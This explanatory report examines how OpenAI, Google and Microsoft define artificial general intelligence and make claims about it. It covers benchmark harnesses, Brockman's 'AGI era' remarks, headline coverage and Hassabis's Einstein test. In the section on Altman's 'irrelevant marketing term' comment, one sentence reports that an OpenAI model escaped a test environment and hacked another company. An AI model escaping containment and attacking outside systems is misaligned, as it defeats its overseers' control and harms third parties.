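# How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI describe their progress toward artificial general intelligence, and how far the claims can be checked

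## What AGI means and what kinds of claim companies make

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. Most software is narrow. A chess program, for example, plays chess better than nearly anyone but can do nothing else. An AGI could do most kinds of mental work that people do. Breadth is separate from level of skill, and researchers call AI well above human ability "superintelligence".

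Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they are working toward AGI or something beyond it. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that at the launch of an OpenAI model on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI might already have been reached. The phrase "AGI era" has no agreed definition, so anyone who wants to check such a claim first has to decide what would count as AGI.

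The three companies are rivals, and two of them are also business partners. Google develops its Gemini models at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. OpenAI was a non-profit research company when Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, described it to the US Congress. By November 2026 it was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Microsoft is OpenAI's main cloud provider, an arrangement that OpenAI (2026) reaffirmed in April. Microsoft earned $10 billion from the connection in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of its revenue, as Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from the company's quarterly filing. Terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025 also allow Microsoft to compete with it by pursuing AGI alone or with others. Until April 2026 the two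 companies' contracts also contained an "AGI clause", which changed each side's rights once AGI arrived.

### From a book title to a corporate goal

Researchers imagined machines with abilities as broad as a human's long before they called this artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A later informal test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee.

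The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in place of human intelligence in almost any operation. The people who made the term popular had not seen the article. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel did not love the phrase, and pointed out that no real system is ever fully general, since each will be better at some problems than at others.

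In the 1990s, a lean decade for AI, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The book's definition emphasized learning. It required an AGI to be able to learn to solve problems it had no information about when it was built. Some of the companies' later definitions leave out this requirement.

Legg later co-founded DeepMind, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes, and brought the idea to what became Google's laboratory. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, made AGI the centre of the company's stated purpose. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as going "all-in on AGI". The meaning of the term has drifted since. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people who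 now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

### Four definitions side by side

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI is in its Charter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a looser one in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle-like tests for AI, gives its own definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid.

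| Whose definition | What counts as AGI | What a tester would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Results at paid work, across most of the economy |
| Altman | AI systems "generally smarter than humans" | Unclear |
| ARC Prize | A system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | How much experience a system needs to learn something new |
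| Morris and colleagues | A ladder of levels; "Competent AGI" comes closest to the usual meaning | Rank among skilled adults on most mental tasks, including learning |

Morris and colleagues credit the Charter's wording with pointing to something measurable and ignoring how the system works inside. But they object that some abilities people count as intelligence have no clear market price. They also argue that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, so a law or a cautious employer could keep a capable system from counting as AGI. They propose judging a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

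Altman's looser phrase is harder to define. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may not have meant the phrase as a threshold, since in the same essay he called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

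ARC Prize's definition grows out of an argument that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes it, a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data, whether or not the system reasons well in general. On this view, a system should be judged by how quickly it learns something nobody trained it for, not by how much it already knows.

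The rows of the Google DeepMind grid show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. English writing, for example, is graded against people fluent in English. The columns show generality, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. A system must reach a level on most mental tasks, not counting physical ones, to earn that level in the general column.

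| Level | Performance | Narrow AI at this level | General AI at this level, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Google's Bard |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None |
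| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues also placed other definitions of AGI on the grid, with most older ones at Competent AGI and the threshold in OpenAI's Charter two rows higher, at Exceptional AGI. A company that declared AGI by the usual standard could therefore still be well short of OpenAI's threshold.

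The grid's creators did not specify which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer scale of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has many grades of performance but treats breadth as a yes-or-no property. Google DeepMind itself has since proposed measuring ten separate mental faculties. Other definitions are also in circulation, including one based on $100 billion of profit, which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists under economic effects.

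### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a model that passes every professional exam, including those in law, medicine and accounting. The model retains nothing from the corrections it receives, so after a week in a new job it is no better than it was on the first morning.

By ARC Prize's definition, a model is not AGI if there is even one skill that a human can acquire and it cannot. This model fails that test because it cannot learn a lot in the first week of a job, as people do.

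The Charter does not immediately settle whether a model that does well on exams but cannot keep learning would count as AGI, because exam results do not measure performance at work. If training had already taught the model to do most paid jobs well, it could outperform people without learning anything further, and would then meet the definition. But much of a job depends on things that no exam covers, such as one firm's clients or the quirks of its software, and a worker who never learns them will probably do worse than one who does. The model would therefore probably not qualify, though only a comparison on the work itself could show this.

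The phrase "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which evidence counts, so supporters would point to a system's exam results and critics to its performance over a week at work.

The general column of the grid includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", and Morris and colleagues call such abilities key prerequisites for generality. If these abilities are compulsory, the model falls short of Competent AGI, however good its exam results. But a level requires only *most* tasks, and the paper leaves open whether any one ability is compulsory, so on a lenient reading the model might rank as Expert AGI. The strict reading fits the paper's emphasis better.

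*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which comes from outside the companies, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten mental abilities at 10% each, and one of them is storing new information in long-term memory. A model that scored zero on memory storage but was perfect on everything else would reach 90%, short of the 100% that AGI requires. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for memory storage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set a much lower bar in 2023, when they argued that that year's language models were already AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. The hypothetical model would easily qualify by that standard.

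Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the claim, which people do make, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only definitions based on task performance alone supported the claim. The Google DeepMind grid, the ten-ability score and Chollet's learning test did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, and the systems date from 2024 and 2025. The individual results may therefore not hold for newer models, but the finding that the definitions give different results is more durable.

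### What goes into a test score

Companies often support their claims about AGI with benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Good benchmarks include some secret tasks, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them without being able to solve the tasks.

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 helps explain the remaining terms. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on it could correctly be given as either 62.7% or 99.9%.

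The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what tools the model has, what information it receives and what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. A second harness used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Switching to the second harness raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9% at the same "high" effort setting. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. They would still test the whole system, since that is what people will use. ARC Prize now reports both scores, reasoning that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies and the other shows what a customer might get.

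A percentage means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and, for each level of each game, took the median number of moves among the players who finished it. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra at its "max" setting needed fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels. The baseline depends heavily on which people are counted. Leaving out those who gave up on a level makes it somewhat stricter. Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the model.

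A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Brockman posted on launch day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", which is fair for the harness with OpenAI's memory features but wrong for the standard one. ARC Prize had announced in advance that it would not treat a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. It called Astra meaningful progress and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

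### Missions, scores, forecasts and milestones

Company statements about AGI come in four kinds, and the evidence that would confirm or sink them differs.

Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define AGI. No measurement of a model could show that sentence to be false, because a mission states a purpose. Outsiders can instead check a company's conduct, especially where it has attached a specific promise to its mission. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Even that promise is hard to check, because somebody has to estimate the chance, and the estimate depends on the definition of AGI.

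Test scores are the easiest claims to check. An outsider can run the same model on the same tasks, with the same harness and settings, and compare the scores. A model can give very different answers to the same task on different tries, so one odd result does not refute a score. A consistent gap does, as does proof that the answers were in the training data. A confirmed score is evidence about the benchmark's tasks, and concluding that the model is AGI takes a separate argument about what those tasks represent.

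A forecast can be proved wrong only if it names an event that people could recognise and a date by which it should happen. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". It gives no exact deadline, and two observers could disagree about whether the prediction had already come true. A checkable version would be "By the end of 2028, AI will make most of the improvements to our training methods, as judged by an outside auditor". Forecasts that come with probabilities are harder to check, because an event given a 70% chance may not happen even if the forecaster made no mistake. Judging such forecasts fairly requires a long record of predictions.

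A milestone claim is the assertion that somebody has crossed a threshold, such as AGI. It needs a definition of the threshold and then evidence, and it is easier to refute than to support. Morris and colleagues point out that a critic can show a system is *not* AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To support the claim, a company would need its system to pass the great majority of a very broad set of tasks, including new ones added by the testers. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

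However, such a finding would do little to disprove Brockman's statement that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). If he had said that Astra meets the Charter's definition, a trial comparing Astra with paid workers in a broad sample of occupations could have proved him wrong.

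## What OpenAI says about its progress

When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", OpenAI had been talking about AGI for eight years, and its leaders had described it in different ways. They had called AGI a goal, given a percentage for how close they were to it, suggested that it might already have passed, and called "AGI" a bad term.

### From the Charter to "very close"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets a demanding standard, since an AGI would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, a University of Sydney researcher, told Information Age that this definition contains "a value judgement", because wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward all affect which work counts as valuable. Care and ethical judgement may count for little. This is a good reason to doubt that the Charter defines intelligence, but it matters less in judging whether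 OpenAI has built what it set out to build, because OpenAI chose the definition.

By early 2023 OpenAI was describing AGI in grander and vaguer terms, writing that it could "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts these phrases with Altman's comments nearly two years later, when he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and that "it will matter much less". One interpretation, implied by Heath's title, is that Altman was now using the term for something more modest. He could also have meant the same technology as before and changed his mind about how fast it would alter people's lives.

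In October 2025 an interviewer asked Altman what united a month of deals and product announcements. He replied that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). He did not separate these three targets, though each would need different evidence. A month later Brockman, who was leading OpenAI's data-centre construction, was more concrete. He described AGI to Fortune (2025) as an engineering challenge from end to end, and reaching an AGI that benefits everyone as "completing the mission". In December Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central reported.

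In April 2026 Brockman said the debate about how far text models could go was over. "It is going to go to AGI," he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The Verge, covering Elon Musk's court fight with OpenAI, reported his estimate of progress under the heading *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. It is not clear what the 80 percent is a percentage of. Brockman did say what he thought was missing: the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and society was still working out how to integrate them.

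On July 28, 2026, Altman told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese-language report by Long Yue (龙玥) that includes a transcript. Altman found it hard to say what GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's leading model, could not do, but he said it could not keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own.

Altman also admitted that people change the standard for AGI, and said that OpenAI's staff in 2019 would have called today's models AGI. Perhaps they would have, but OpenAI already had its Charter in 2019, and applying it would have meant asking how well the models did paid work across the economy. His remark is better evidence of how impressed his colleagues would have been than of whether the models meet the company's standard.

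In December 2025, Altman said AGI might already have gone by, but in July 2026 he said it was still a little way off. At the end of August, according to the Japanese headline of Ledge.ai (2026), *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し*, he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that "can be called AGI" by the end of the year. He could not have been using a single fixed threshold for AGI in all three statements. He may have been speaking loosely in interviews, but because his remarks are inconsistent, none of them alone can represent the company's position.

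### "An irrelevant marketing term"

On the first episode of the podcast from Sources, a newsletter by the journalist Alex Heath, Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. The episode came out on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

Altman made the remark in a long interview about OpenAI's plans. According to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, the topics included Astra, competition with Anthropic, "reaching AGI", and why OpenAI had slowed parts of its research after one of its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Altman was not denying that AGI was near, and Siegler noticed that he, like Brockman two days later, was already describing the moment as the time people would look back on as AGI's arrival.

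Altman therefore dismissed the term "AGI" while suggesting that AGI itself might already be here. The two positions are consistent, since a man of fifty can call himself middle-aged even though "middle-aged" is poorly defined. The remark is more awkward for OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If the mission's central term is irrelevant, it is hard to see how anyone, including OpenAI, could tell whether the company had succeeded.

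### The briefing, sentence by sentence

Brockman briefed reporters on September 3, before the Astra launch. According to the New Stack report that Siegler quotes, he acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". He then made several statements, some much stronger than others.

Brockman asked the reporters to imagine looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI really began. He thought the answer was "going to be about this time" and "might be about this model". He was predicting what people will conclude later, and he was surer about the period than about Astra. Somebody could ask AI researchers in 2028 when AGI arrived, but Brockman did not say whose opinion would count or how much time "about this time" covers.

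He was more specific before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said AGI might have come with OpenAI's previous model or with Astra, or might come with the next one, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This may be the most checkable claim he made that week, because a pollster could show a sample of people what each of the three models can do and count how many say it qualifies as AGI. The poll would test his claim about people's opinions, but it wouldn't measure the models themselves.

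He said at the briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, which is a very weak claim because a reasonable feeling can still be wrong.

Greg Brockman's statement "I think we're there" is much stronger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes it from the Washington Post, along with Brockman's statement that he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". He was giving a personal opinion, and neither quotation includes a definition of AGI, so reporters supplied their own. Constantin explained that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's definition. The two articles therefore presented the same briefing as two different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

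Leaving the verdict to the reader makes sense under the looser definition, but less so under the Charter's. Once someone has decided which work to include, whether a system meets the Charter's definition is a question of fact.

A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI and Microsoft had indeed dropped the AGI clause in April, which may explain why he felt free to speak. The rest of his answer fits badly with his interview with Fortune ten months before, because it is usually much harder to tell when a spiritual concept has been achieved than when engineers have finished building something.

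Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," a line short enough to fit in a headline. It assumes that the era has begun, though as a greeting it is neither true nor false. His earlier statements had all included a qualification, or at least "I think", but this one had neither.

### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI's written launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not claim that Astra is AGI. The letters "AGI" appear only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. The word "era" appears once, when Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says "end of one era, start of another". OpenAI put that quotation at the head of a passage about science and mathematics.

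The page's main claims compare Astra with other products. OpenAI calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what people intend. Outsiders can check this comparison, and the page itself contains some evidence against it. In OpenAI's own table of results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. The tables also omit GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work, so a reader who wanted to apply the Charter's definition would have to rely on narrower tests of professional tasks.

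OpenAI was bolder on its user forum, where *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* opens with the line "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." Read literally, that comes close to claiming AGI for desk work, and it is false. According to the launch page, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Few people read slogans literally, but unlike Brockman's remarks at the briefing, this one makes a definite claim about how general Astra is.

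OpenAI chose the plain style of the launch page deliberately. The Stratechery interviewer told Brockman that the post was "very matter of fact" and contrasted it with competitors' announcements. Brockman said that the team spends a lot of time on how to present its work. He linked the style to a belief that people should keep control of AI, and to the question of whether to talk about a model as a tool or as a person. He did not mention the absence of the term AGI, so the evidence about that is indirect, but a company this careful about its wording probably left out such a major claim on purpose.

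Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at a company event that he thought AGI had arrived, but the announcement customers read did not include this claim. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) accurately reported on launch day that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI", but that Brockman personally thinks it is.

### Which hedges reached the headlines

Brockman said he was speaking for himself and was not certain that Astra was the model people would one day credit with reaching artificial general intelligence. Headline writers treated these two qualifications very differently. Some outlets worked from the briefing, including the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, which reported it second-hand in *OpenAI объявила о начале эры общего искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Others worked from the written page, including 9to5Google in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

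| Source | Headline | Who makes the claim | Is there any doubt about AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fried, for Axios | "Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts | OpenAI | No |
| Constantin, for The Next Web | OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived | Brockman | No |
| Android Authority | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one of its founders thinks AGI is here | A founder | Some ("thinks") |
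| RIA Novosti | OpenAI announces the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (translated) | OpenAI | No |
| 9to5Google | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Nobody | The headline does not mention AGI |

Five headlines are too few to represent the coverage, but they show how widely accounts differed within about a day. None of them makes clear that Brockman left the judgment to the reader.

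The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Fried reported that Brockman was giving a personal belief and leaving users to decide, and Axios's page title for search engines was "OpenAI releases new model GPT-6 Astra, says it may represent AGI". That title includes the doubt but still attributes the statement to the company rather than to Brockman.

Some reports also changed the claim in their text. Franzen opened by writing that, according to the company, Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI, which attributed Brockman's view to OpenAI and replaced his "might" with "likely". RIA Novosti, citing Business Insider, began by stating that OpenAI had said Astra reached AGI, and only further down quoted Brockman giving his own opinion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) made a weaker claim, describing the model as a leap that "gets closer to" AGI. The following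 Monday, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release, without Brockman's "might" or his framing of the claim as a personal opinion.

Brockman supplied the phrase but did not write any of these headlines. On launch day Siegler predicted that "every headline is going to be that quote". Axios used it in its headline, as did Franzen's article in VentureBeat, but Android Authority and 9to5Google did not.

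### A gradual change or a claim that cannot fail

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would agree on, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He was more or less saying that the change is under way but that he cannot date it. An honest insider would say the same if AI systems gain abilities one after another and people disagree about which abilities matter, because there may then never be a model that everyone recognises as the first AGI. Similarly, nobody can name the date on which the Industrial Revolution began. Altman had already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum in 2023, so OpenAI did not invent the idea for the Astra launch.

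Seen this way, Brockman's hedges make his claim more accurate, because he presented it as his opinion and did not impose his threshold on people who use a different one. Earlier, when he put OpenAI 80 percent of the way to AGI, he had complained that capable models were poorly connected to the world. Astra's most prominent improvement is that it can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so developers no longer have to write a special connection for each program. Brockman called this ability "almost this universal connector". If he believed that connection was most of what remained, it was reasonable for him to change his mind when a model largely provided it.

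Altman's two gaps are harder to fit into this account. The launch page reports no results on physical tasks. As for continuous learning, Astra can keep notes during long programming sessions and search its earlier work, but this does not change the model itself. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores its memories in written notes or in its weights, the numbers set by training. He cares more about whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to them. That standard is defensible, and notes may well be enough for many jobs. But it is probably lower than the one Altman had in mind in July, so some of the apparent progress between July and September may come from a change of standard.

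Critics can accept that change is gradual and still object that Brockman should name a test for AGI, even if the term is too vague for him to name a date. Nobody can say exactly when a growing child becomes tall, but the child's height can be measured. OpenAI's Charter has included a test for AGI since 2018.

Without a test, it is hard to see how Brockman could turn out to be wrong. If Astra disappoints, he can point out that he said only that it *might* be the model and that readers should judge for themselves. If people later credit OpenAI's next model, he can point to the words "about this time". If they settle on Astra, he can say that he, as OpenAI's president, announced it on the day. The company immediately gets the publicity of a declaration, and can truthfully say that it never made one. Siegler, who thinks Brockman was simply using AGI as the marketing term it has become, asks what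 the downside could be and answers "Absolutely nothing!" Siegler also points out that OpenAI did much to overload the term. The Verge makes the same complaint in the title of a podcast episode about the launch, *AGI is whatever you want it to be*.

The appeal to fuzziness is also selective. Brockman described progress toward AGI as 80 percent complete, which implies a defined endpoint. In the Stratechery interview he used AGI as the name of a product, saying that OpenAI wanted to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack".

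His impressions may not be a reliable guide either. He recalled "feeling the reality of it" in the first week after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, when a technology his colleagues had dreamed about seemed to have become real. But he also said that whenever OpenAI has a new model, "all we see is just flaws in the previous one". If that pattern holds, the people who built Astra will think it much less like AGI once they have its successor.

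Johnson's objection that the hype moves too quickly from particular tests to an "AGI era" is fair. She also told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But without an adequate measure, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either, so her reasoning supports at most suspending judgement.

The argument that AGI arrives gradually is sound, but it would better support a different claim from the one Brockman made. Someone who believes it has good reason to report progress in detail, such as which jobs Astra does better than the people who now hold them, which jobs it does worse, and how both lists have changed since GPT-5.6. OpenAI's launch page does not include these lists.

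## What Google says about its progress

In October 2026, Google's Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years, sooner than he used to predict, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A month earlier, OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". In a July essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has".

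Unlike OpenAI's Charter, this definition does not mention work or economic value. It is also strict, because the word "all" means that one missing ability rules a system out. A company that uses it is unlikely to declare AGI too early, but it could keep answering "not yet" for a very long time, since critics can nearly always find another thing that a brain does that a machine doesn't. The definition is much more useful if Hassabis says which abilities he thinks are missing.

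### Consistency and invention

Hassabis has long complained that AI systems are uneven. In an interview before 2026, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he called them very strong in some areas but "surprisingly weak and flawed" in others, and said that an AGI should be reliable across all cognitive tasks. In February 2026 he added that AI systems sometimes fail at simple maths problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Outsiders can check this without Google's help by looking for easy tasks that a new model gets wrong.

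He also thinks that AI systems do not invent. In the earlier interview, he said that a program can play Go like a world champion, but asked whether it could invent Go. He wanted a system to form its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove the ones that people had already stated.

Hassabis turned this second complaint into what is now known as the Einstein test. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces the idea to an interview at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on February 17, 2026. Researchers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said.

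By May he was describing a version based on physics from before 1905 and on special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, which he said current systems "clearly can't" derive, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. Cheng Qian (程浅, 2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes another version, with a cut-off of 1901, that asks for all of Einstein's famous 1905 papers, which also covered the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and the equation E = mc².

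The difficulty of the test depends on the cut-off date. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration, so the training data for a model with that cut-off would include his own first steps toward general relativity. A 1901 cut-off removes that help, but the model would have to make several separate discoveries, and a tester would have to decide whether one is enough.

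### Attempts to run the Einstein test

Several small teams have tried this, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin 张佳欣, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on their results. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on data from before 1900. He then described to it some physical effects that were already observable at the time, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. On the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

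Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model with a 1930 cut-off, but later knowledge leaked into the training data because some historical documents carry the wrong date and digitised collections contain errors. The model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If a model with such a leak passed the Einstein test, nobody could be sure that the answer had not been in its training data.

These failures are weak evidence of what the best models could do. Independent researchers have far less computing power than Google, and the surviving text from before 1900 is a small fraction of what a modern model is trained on. Hla's prompts gave his model some help by pointing to the puzzles that mattered, and noticing those was a large part of Einstein's achievement. A laboratory with Google's resources could run a much stronger version of the test.

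Even a perfectly run test would measure only inventiveness, one of the two abilities that Hassabis says current systems lack. A system that derived relativity might still fail at simple arithmetic or forget a conversation, and so fall short of his definition. Failing the test would show even less, because almost every human would fail too. If Hassabis replied that his standard is everything the human brain can do, and that Einstein had a human brain, he would be asking for a system that matches the best people in every field. That is far above the level that Google DeepMind's 2023 grid calls Competent AGI.

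One of the laboratory's own researchers has argued that language models cannot pass the test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides discovery into three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. The paper argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to find general relativity by induction, and that he could not have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have made an abductive "jump", and argues that language models have no mechanism for one.

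The argument about Einstein is persuasive, but the claim about language models needs separate evidence. Some experiments support it. In one, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and Zhang reports that the model came up with a different wrong law for each. But in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced small new abstractions. If he is right, the ability to invent comes in degrees, and Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" is too strong.

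### The cognitive framework, step by step

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a broader and more ordinary way to measure progress. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks, and the remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | Among the five largest gaps in testing? |
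|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | No |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | No |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | Yes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | Yes |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information, and discarding what is out of date | No |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | No |
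| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Yes |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach | Yes |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | No |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding well | Yes |

The protocol starts with a large set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty. If a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test measures search rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks to vary in format and difficulty and to stay secret, and they want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

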